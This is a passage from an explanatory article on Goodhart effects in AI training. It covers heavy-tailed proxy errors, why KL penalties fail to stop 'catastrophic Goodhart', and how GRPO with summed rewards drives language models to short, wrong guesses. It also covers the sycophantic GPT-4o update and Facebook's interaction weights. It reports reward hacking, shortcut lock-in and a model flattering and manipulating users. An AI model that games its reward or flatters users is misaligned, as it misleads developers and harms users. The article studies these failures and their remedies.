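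Compactness also excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below zero, every affordable state has a utility of at least zero, however extreme it is, and the set of such states extends without limit in some directions. Neth's example replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps utility between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states as before, and maximising happiness alone still leads to the corner. Compactness is therefore the right condition for unlimited loss, but people can still lose a great deal when it does not hold.

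Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy then never gives the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

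Actual Balance holds for the recommender's original feed because its utility starts at 18.8, and no feed with zero diversity can exceed 17.3. But harm is possible even when Actual Balance fails. A feed that starts with ad revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7 has a utility of 16, so Actual Balance fails because some feeds with no diversity would be better. Maximising ad revenue and engagement still lowers its utility to 14.1.

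Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once someone grants that the system will remove all diversity and that no feasible gain could make up for the loss, little is left to prove. Its advantage is that designers can discuss it without assigning numbers, because it depends only on which states are better than others. The recommender's designers could ask whether they would accept a feed with no diversity in return for anything the system could offer. Few people could answer the same kind of question about compactness.

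When numbers are available, Neth suggests comparing the loss from the proxy with what must be given up to do better. The recommender ends 5.9 points below the best state, so measuring and maximising the true utility would be worthwhile if it meant giving up no more than 5.9 points. The recommender also ends 4.7 points below the original feed. These results all describe where the system ends up but, as Neth acknowledges, they don't show how soon it gets there.

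### Errors in the scores

Including an objective in the proxy doesn't help much if its score is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M. In most of their results the error is independent of the goal, so knowing how good an option is gives no information about its error.

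The answer depends on the tails. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal distribution has a light tail. An example of a heavy tail is a power law in which the chance falls like 1/x³.

Suppose the goal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two kinds of error. The first is normal with the same standard deviation. The second is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.87.

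| Options with a score above | Average goal with normal error | Average goal with power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, on average half of a high score reflects the true value of the goal, however high the score. With power-law errors, selecting for higher scores helps at first, but the benefit then shrinks until the chosen options are no better than random ones. The goal's true value exceeds 10 with a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴, while the error exceeds 10 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so almost every option that scores above 10 has a fairly ordinary true value and a huge error.

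El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same pattern when the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential, the average value of the goal rises to a plateau as selection on the measure gets stricter, which is a weak Goodhart effect. If the error follows a power law, the average rises and then drops back to its original level, which is a strong Goodhart effect. When both the goal and the error follow power laws, the measure stays excellent if the error has the lighter tail, but selecting on it eventually becomes counterproductive if the error's tail is much heavier.

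They also suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have heavy tails. If the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995, and AI training searches far more selectively than the top 1%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran a small simulation in which a recommender chooses content for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used in place of the goal underestimates this drift. They sampled 100,000 versions of the recommender, and the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, whereas the version with the highest measure scored 986. They don't consider this evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that choosing the version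 with the highest measure can give a poor result even when the measure correlates well with the goal.

### One heavy tail in a sum

A weighted sum adds up the errors of all its scores, and a single heavy-tailed error can decide which option wins. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a result that explains this. Take the sum of two independent quantities, one with a heavy tail and one with a sufficiently lighter tail, and keep only the cases in which the sum exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average of the lighter-tailed quantity goes back to what it was without any selection. (The heavy tail has to meet a slightly stronger condition, which power laws satisfy.)

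Suppose the assistant's developers add up scores for correctness, brevity and safety, and choose the version with the highest total from a very large number of versions. The errors in the correctness and brevity scores are small and normally distributed, but the error in the safety score has a power-law tail, so that score is occasionally far too high. If these quantities are independent, the chosen version will probably have an enormous error in its safety score. Its correctness, brevity and actual safety will be about average, even though the developers measured the first two quite well.

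Reducing the weight on safety only delays this. If an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, then a weight of 0.1 makes the weighted error 1,000 times less likely to exceed any given high threshold. The chance that it exceeds 10 is then one in a million, which is still vastly higher than for a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1. With enough options to choose from, the safety error still determines which one is chosen.

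### When errors depend on the goal

Leaving out an attribute can also be described as an error. The recommender's proxy equals its true utility minus diversity and well-being, so its error is −(diversity + well-being). This error always lies between −14.1 and 0, so it has no heavy tail, but optimising the proxy still does harm. The results for independent errors don't apply here because the resource limit makes the error depend on the attributes in the proxy.

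El-Mhamdi and Hoang show how bad the results can be when the error depends on the goal. In one of their constructions, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. Very high scores then come mostly from very bad options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out two cases in which the goal and the error are dependent. In one, they are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options falls to zero, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this effect benign. A falling correlation among the top options therefore does not by itself show that selection has stopped working.

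In the other case, the goal is exponential and the error follows a power law, with large errors mostly occurring where the goal is small. Selection pushes the goal to its minimum of zero. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the results for independent errors suggest. This happens because, in this construction, a lighter tail means that a given large error comes with an even smaller goal. Two cases are not a general theory, but they show that when error and goal are linked, the error's tail alone doesn't determine how selection affects the goal.

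Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know the tail of the error because they can't write down the true goal. They consider a strong Goodhart effect a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The theorems they cite don't support a conclusion this strong, because an unknown tail could also be benign. They also argue that errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about real systems and not a mathematical result.

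### Why a KL penalty doesn't cure heavy tails

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually penalise it for moving far from its starting point, the base model. This is similar in spirit to impact minimisation. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. If the new model gives answer x with probability π(x) and the base model gives it with probability π0(x), the divergence is the sum over all answers of π(x) log(π(x)/π0(x)). Training then maximises

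average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model is accurate on the sort of answers the base model gives, so a model that stays close to them can't exploit its errors very much.

Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting KL divergence from the base model fails to limit the average reward if the reward has a heavy tail under that model. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It behaves almost exactly like the base model, but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward.

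The table shows why the penalty is too weak. Suppose the new model gives answers with rewards above a threshold x slightly more often than the base model, and otherwise behaves the same way. The base model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ in the first two rows and e^−x, the boundary between heavy and light tails, in the last two.

| Chance of a reward above x | Threshold | How often the new model exceeds it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
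|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/x³ | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^−x | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 |
| e^−x | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the new model can make its high-reward answers rarer and more extreme, which keeps the gain the same and brings the penalty close to zero. With the exponential tail, the penalty stays at about 10 because the base model was so unlikely to give the extreme answers. If the enormous rewards are errors, the true utility hardly changes, because 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the reward can be arbitrarily high while the answers are no better than the base model's.

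Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, since penalising changes in its actions can be ineffective. According to Kwa and colleagues, the weakness remains if KL is used to measure those changes. Other measures of distance may work better. Capping the reward prevents the problem but can introduce another. For example, an agent that trades shares should care about very large gains and losses, and a capped reward would teach it to ignore them.

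Their proof shows only that such policies exist. Training might never find one, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed level. A model that has reached that level could still raise its reward by making its rare errors more extreme, which would make its ordinary answers worse.

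The penalty does work if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true utility is also unbounded and has a light tail, the true utility of the best policy rises without limit as developers relax the penalty.

They also examined the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, built on models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger reward model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, but using the best one they found in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The models were small even for 2024, and the search covered a tiny part of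 the possible sequences.

Light tails in the reward don't mean that the reward is safe to optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that training too hard on small reward models lowers the true utility, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and they give an example of how this could matter. Suppose the quality of answers is normal with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for those within one standard deviation of the average it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. Even so, the highest scores come from mediocre answers with lucky errors, since an error of 6 is far more common than a quality of 6. As selection gets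 stricter, the average quality of the chosen answers levels off at 1, the top of that middle range, however high the scores go. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at zero, but within the middle range the better answers need less luck to reach a high score.)

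## Training language models on a sum of rewards

A language model trained on the sum of a correctness score and a brevity score can lose most of its accuracy. This can happen even when a program computes both scores by checking a maths answer against an answer key and counting its words, which can avoid most of the errors of a learned reward model.

A language model trained on the sum of an accuracy reward and a brevity reward can end up giving short, wrong answers, with the total rising as accuracy falls. Either the policy with the highest total is bad, or training stalled before reaching a good policy with a higher total. To find out which, developers have to compare the total of the policy they got with the totals of other policies the model could have learned.

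### How group-relative training works

Most of the experiments below use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight.
2. A program or a reward model scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
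4. The algorithm makes the tokens (word fragments) of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before the third step. Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and one for being short. In a group of eight, one answer is correct but long, four are short but wrong, and three are long and wrong. Five answers total 1 point and three total 0. All five get the same advantage, 0.77, so the update reinforces the only correct answer as much as each of the four short, wrong ones.

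Giving brevity a smaller weight may not solve this, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weights, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and the problem is so hard that all eight answers are wrong. If only one of them is short, its total is 0.1 and the others have 0. Its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and would be the same if brevity had a weight of 1 or 0.001, so the small weight has no effect on problems this hard.

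### A model in which the shortcut scores higher

Li and colleagues study the bad optimum in a simple model with two pass-or-fail rewards. The *primary* reward is for what the developers mainly want, here correctness, and the *auxiliary* reward is for something extra, here brevity. The policy chooses between a shortcut, a careful answer and a useless answer that earns nothing. The table gives the chance of each result:

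| | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Careful answer | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ is the chance that a careful answer is correct when it does not earn both rewards.

A formula f turns the two results into one number. It is *symmetric* if being correct only and being short only give the same value, as they do in a sum with equal weights. The shortcut's expected value then exceeds the careful answer's by

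(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

With probability η, the shortcut and the careful answer each earn both rewards. Otherwise the shortcut always earns one reward, while the careful answer earns one only with probability ρ. For a plain sum with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut averages 1.1 and the careful answer 1.01, a lead of 0.09 for the shortcut, even though the shortcut is correct 10% of the time and the careful answer 91%. On harder problems, with ρ = 0.3, the shortcut's lead grows to 0.63.

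Theorem 1 in the paper shows that GRPO moves towards giving the shortcut every time, whatever policy it starts from, if η and ρ are below 1 and f is symmetric, never falls when a reward is added, and is higher for one reward than for none. The proof follows the average update and ignores the randomness of sampling. In a calculation with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, Li and colleagues started from a policy that gave careful answers 45% of the time and shortcuts 5%. Careful answers became more common at first, so a short trial run would have looked like a success, but the shortcut reached 99% after 10,235 updates.

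Whether the shortcut is bad depends on the true utility. If the true utility is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity, the careful answer is worth 0.83 and the shortcut 0.19. The shortcut would not be a failure for developers who valued brevity as much as correctness. The theorem therefore describes a sum with the wrong weights and shows that GRPO reliably finds its bad optimum.

### Nine-token answers

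Li and colleagues tested this on two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which they trained on hard maths problems for 500 steps. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was for answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it was for a negative final answer, which imitates a faulty grader, since the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows pass@4, the share of new problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts:

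| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Lagrangian method | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

When correctness and brevity had equal weight, both models' answers averaged nine tokens after training, just enough for a guess in the required format. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the smaller model answered 1 and showed no working. The correct answer is 4. Results were similar in programming, where Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.593 when trained for correctness only and 0.350 with an added reward for fast programs.

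The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.076 on the maths problems, lower than even the guessing model. But the untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens, and the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off, so the model trained on correctness alone is the fairer comparison.

The damage was smaller in some other tests. Qwen3-30B, a larger model with a limit of 4,096 tokens, got 71% of answers right after training on correctness alone and 58% after training on equally weighted rewards for correctness and brevity. With the reward for negative answers, however, its accuracy fell to 4%.

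### Bad optimum or stalled training?

The paper's figures for accuracy and brevity make it possible to work out how each policy scores on each sum. For Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, they give the following totals (accuracy here is for a single attempt):

| Training reward | Accuracy | Share of short answers | Total with equal weights of 0.5 | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
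| Equal weights | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Gate | 0.438 | 0.705 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

With equal weights, guessing scores 0.60, more than either of the accurate policies, so the sum is at fault, as in the theorem. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing scores only 0.28, whereas the model that ignored brevity scores 0.47, so GRPO ended far below a total that the same model could reach. The other two failures with these weights were both on the smaller model. Training reached 0.24 in the brevity setting, where 0.29 was possible, and 0.12 in the negative setting, where 0.28 was possible. In all three cases, the weighted sum ranked the policies sensibly, but training failed to maximise it.

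The cancelled weights are a likely reason. In the simple model, Li and colleagues found no safe weight on the auxiliary reward when careful answers succeed at most 20% of the time, even at a thousandth of the primary reward's weight. With the smaller model, they varied the weight on negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative.

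A variant called Dr.GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. In the simple model, it avoids the shortcut whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues report experiments with it only for equal weights. The shortcut has the higher total in that case anyway, and the models collapsed. Dr.GRPO might well avoid the shortcut with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but those experiments don't test that.

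Even with equal weights, training did not find the best policy for the sum. The gate-trained model gave answers that were both correct and short 33.2% of the time. A policy that gave those same answers, and guessed whenever its answer would otherwise run over 200 tokens, would always answer briefly and would be right at least 33.2% of the time, for a total of at least 0.67. The nine-token guesses therefore arose partly because the sum ranks guessing above long correct answers, and partly because training missed short reasoning that would have scored higher.

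Recovering from a collapse is hard, even with the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight on a constraint until the constraint holds. Li and colleagues used it to require that at least half of the answers be short. Once that was true, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps, and from then on only correctness was rewarded. The models still finished the 500 steps with nine-token guesses, because a model that never writes out a solution is never rewarded for one.

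This is a narrow test of constraints, because the constraint applied only to brevity and set no minimum for correctness. The method also did better on two Llama models with a brevity reward. Their accuracy stayed above 0.6, compared with 0.766 when correctness was the only reward.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Li and colleagues' own remedy, *Trust-Anchored Gating*, gives the auxiliary reward only to answers that earn the primary one. With R_P for the primary reward, R_A for the auxiliary one and a positive number λ, the gated reward is

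R = R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. A short wrong answer always has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive. Li and colleagues prove that, in their simple model, GRPO moves towards giving the careful answer every time. The result holds for any starting policy and any positive λ, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

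In the experiments, the gate shortened the answers and kept most of the accuracy. With the gate, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.581 using an average of 175 tokens, compared with 0.634 and 310 tokens when rewarded for correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers, the gate did about as well as correctness alone on both models.

The gate still lets brevity make up for some loss of correctness. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems with long answers and 40% with short ones. With λ = 1, long answers earn an average of 0.35 and short answers 0.40, so the gate favours the less accurate policy. In general, it favours short answers if their accuracy is more than 1/(1 + λ) times that of long ones. The proof doesn't cover this case because, in the simple model, careful answers and shortcuts are equally likely to be both correct and short. The fall in Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy from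 0.503 to 0.438 may be an example of this effect. A smaller λ would limit the loss of accuracy but also weaken the reward for brevity.

Developers also need to know which reward is primary. If they don't know, Li and colleagues suggest training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and choosing the reward whose copy has changed least from the original. They reason that the original model almost never gives shortcut answers, so learning a shortcut takes a large change. They measure the change by KL divergence per token on the trained copy's answers. For Qwen3-4B, it was 1.01 for correctness and 4.18 for brevity, and the method picked correctness in every setting they tried. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the true utility.

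The evidence has other limits. Li and colleagues built the auxiliary rewards for the experiments themselves, and both of their proofs assume two pass-or-fail rewards. The gate also requires a single primary reward, but an assistant that has to be both correct and safe has two. The paper leaves that case to future work.

### When accuracy falls and the total rises

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examine stalled training more directly in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 maths problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and keeping to a length limit. Each reward goes up to 1, so a perfect answer earns 3.

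Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length rewards together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Most answers were now short, well formatted and wrong, and earned 2 points. A correct answer with the same format and length would have earned 3, but the model had almost stopped producing any. If every answer in a group is wrong, the accuracy reward is the same for all of them and has no effect on the update. Yuan and colleagues call this *shortcut lock-in*.

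The table compares several ways of setting the weights, tested on three sets of competition and school maths problems. Scores are averages out of 100. *Delta weighting*, from an earlier method called DRBO, gives more weight to the objectives that have recently improved most.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
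| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Delta weighting | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Equal fixed weights gave worse results on all three objectives than either the accuracy-heavy weights or delta weighting, so training with equal weights did not find the best policy even for an equal-weight sum. The training algorithm also affected the outcome. With the same equal weights, PPO, an older method that trains a second model to predict rewards, reached an accuracy of 54.3 but scored far lower than the newer method on format (53.5) and length (55.8).

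### Adaptive weights

The adaptive weights in the last row are Yuan and colleagues' own method, *Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection*. It updates the weights during training using three signals for each objective: how far it lags behind the others, how much it varies, and whether it has stopped improving. If objective i has a recent average of m_i, a standard deviation of s_i and a latest change of d_i, and m is the average over all objectives, then with the default settings

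U_i = softplus(5(m − m_i)) × (1 + s_i/m_i) × softplus(−5d_i)

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x), a smooth function that stays positive. The method then rescales the U values so that the weights average 1.

At step 40, accuracy averaged 0.09, and format and length averaged about 0.94 each. If all three rewards were pass-or-fail and had not changed recently, the weights would be about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.06 for each of the others. A short, well-formatted wrong answer would then earn 0.13 instead of 2, and a correct answer that failed on format and length would earn 2.87 instead of 1.

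On Qwen3-4B, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 37.5 to 60.7, above the untrained model's 55.9, but lowered the average of the three objectives from 75.4 to 66.8. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer reasoning, so the model often reaches the 3,000-token limit before it can finish its answer in the required format. The adaptive result is clearly better if accuracy is what matters, but worse if the three objectives matter equally. Developers who prefer it never wanted equal weights, so for them the equally weighted sum was also partly at fault.

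The results for questions that need cited sources are easier to interpret because both objectives improved. With Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive weights raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. In open-ended conversation, where the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rise together, the average score rose by only about half a point.

Unlike the gate, adaptive weights don't require a primary reward. They give more weight to whichever objective lags. In the maths experiment, that happened to be the most important one, but an unimportant objective that was impossible to improve would also gain weight. Developers can counter this by building their own priorities into the weights. When Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy double priority, they got 60.2, almost the same as without it.

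### Predicting which objective will fall

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for which objectives a training step will improve. They consider an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(εs) and rescales, where s is the answer's total and ε is a small step size. An answer whose total is above the average becomes more likely by a factor of roughly 1 + ε(s − average s). The average of any reward r therefore changes by about

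ε × Cov(r, s)

where Cov is the covariance over the model's own answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. In words, an objective improves if answers with a high total also tend to do well on it.

A reward's covariance with a weighted sum is the weighted sum of its covariances with each reward in the sum. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct but fail on format and length, and the other half are wrong but pass on both. Accuracy has a covariance of 0.25 with itself and −0.25 with each of the other two rewards. With equal weights of 1, its covariance with the total is −0.25, so a step of ε = 0.1 lowers accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.475. Accuracy rises only if its weight exceeds the other two weights combined.

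The rule also helps explain lock-in. When only 1% of the answers are correct, the three covariances are about 0.01 in size, down from 0.25 at 50%. Even with good weights, accuracy then recovers about 25 times more slowly at first than it would from 50%.

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards, including weighted sums, Lagrangian methods and methods that combine the gradients of separate objectives. They counted *interference* when one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. On maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, 19 of 30 training runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Whether a sum of rewards is safe depends a good deal on the model. Eighteen of the 19 runs were on two Qwen2.5 models, while on Qwen3-1.7B-Base only the plain weighted sum showed interference.

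They also checked whether reinforcement learning alone could explain the drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base ended with an accuracy of 0.535 when they trained it only on accuracy and 0.359 when they trained it on a weighted sum of all three rewards, so most of the drop came from combining the rewards.

The covariance rule only partly predicted declines. In an instruction-following task, helpfulness didn't improve, and its covariance with the total was negative on 42% of prompts. But in the maths task, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. In a summarisation task, coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, though its covariance was negative on only 1.9% of prompts.

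Lu and Jiang's explanation, that the rule describes a single small step, can't be complete, because accuracy can't fall over a series of steps that each raise it. The idealised update also adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, whereas real training changes parameters that all prompts share. Learning to be brief on easy problems could therefore shorten the answers to hard ones, an effect the rule leaves out.

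They offer another explanation for the differences between models. Training can stall if the gradient becomes small while the total reward is still far from its maximum, and their analysis suggests that this is more likely when a model gives the best answer a low probability. This fits Li and colleagues' collapsed models, which almost never wrote out a solution. However, the analysis makes the strong assumption that the gradients from a good answer's separate tokens reinforce each other.

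Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target, and never lowers it. In the best maths setting, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and lowered the brevity score from 0.959 to 0.859. Accuracy's covariance never reached the target there, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total. The gain may therefore come simply from steadily increasing that weight. COVER didn't prevent the collapse in the summarisation task.

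### Normalising each reward separately

A reward's variance is part of its covariance with the total, so rewards that vary more have more influence on training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) corrects for this by normalising each reward separately, subtracting its group average and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding the results. In the earlier group of eight, with one long correct answer and four short guesses, plain GRPO gave all five an advantage of 0.77. With separate normalisation, the correct answer gets 1.65 and each guess gets 0.62, because being correct is rarer in this group than being short.

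*GDPO* (2026) uses the same idea and then rescales the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. *MO-GRPO* reports better results than GRPO in translation and instruction following, and *GDPO* reports better results than GRPO in tool calling, where a model has to call other software correctly.

Other comparisons are less consistent. When Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained models to write database queries, GDPO raised average accuracy from 65.4% to 67.3% on a smaller model and from 70.9% to 71.6% on a larger one. In instruction following, the gains were at most 0.3 points, less than the variation between training runs. The gain was much larger in Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, where GDPO with equal weights reached an accuracy of 52.5, compared with 37.5 for GRPO. But in Li and colleagues'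 main maths experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed in all four settings. With a brevity reward on Qwen3-4B, its pass@4 was 0.217, about the same as for the plain sum.

Separate normalisation can't help when every answer in a group is wrong, because correctness then contributes nothing and brevity alone determines the update. It can also strengthen a shortcut that is still rare. Only about 1% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's answers were under 200 tokens. When one short answer appears in a group of eight, brevity alone adds 2.65 to its advantage, as much as correctness adds when only one answer in the group is correct. The method gives the rewards equal influence, which doesn't suit developers who care mainly about correctness.

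Zhai and colleagues point out that GDPO still spreads each reward's advantage evenly over every token of an answer. If a query is well formatted but selects the wrong column, the formatting reward also reinforces the choice of that column. Their method feeds the answer back through the model with and without the information used to check one reward, such as the reference query. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get a larger share of that reward's advantage. Average accuracy on database queries rose to 68.6% on the smaller model and 73.2% on the larger one. The rewards in this task mostly support each other, since a query has to run before it can return the right result. The gains therefore don't show whether the method would prevent a collapse when a wrong answer can still earn a reward for being short.

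## Cases in products and in language-model agents

In most of the training experiments so far, researchers chose the rewards themselves, and some chose rewards they expected to conflict. The evidence from outside these experiments is messier. Companies combine several scores in products that millions of people use, but they publish little about the weights and often change several things at once. Researchers have also asked existing language models to manage several objectives over many steps, to see whether the models let one objective collapse.

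### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic* (eager to please). The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's fullest explanation of the sycophancy in its April update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals are used and on their "relative weighting". The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been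 keeping sycophancy in check.

As with the four versions of the assistant, changing the weights can change which answer scores highest, even if every signal stays the same. OpenAI's explanation doesn't establish that this happened. It includes no formula, weights or measurements, and OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thinks each may have contributed when combined. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to compare the updated model with one trained without the new signal, and the explanation includes no such comparison.

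The new signal may also have been a poor measure. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at the time, which is weak evidence that the answer was good for them. OpenAI said in an earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user reposted that statement on OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it, as one would expect of a model trained partly on user approval. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. Those included results on mathematics and coding, so this failure was much milder than the nine-token guesses in the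 training experiments.

### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

Much more is known about the weights in Facebook's News Feed, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal documents. Metz reported for CNN Business that in late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Facebook responded in early 2018 by ranking posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

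In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructs the formula. For each post a user might see, a model predicts the probability of each type of interaction, such as a like or a comment. The formula takes a weighted sum of these probabilities and adjusts the sum for how close the user is to whoever posted.

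According to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Here is how two posts would compare with made-up predictions:

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.60 |
| Political attack | 5% | 6% | 5% | 1.85 |

The photo gets more interactions in total, but the political attack scores three times as much because people argue about it in the comments.

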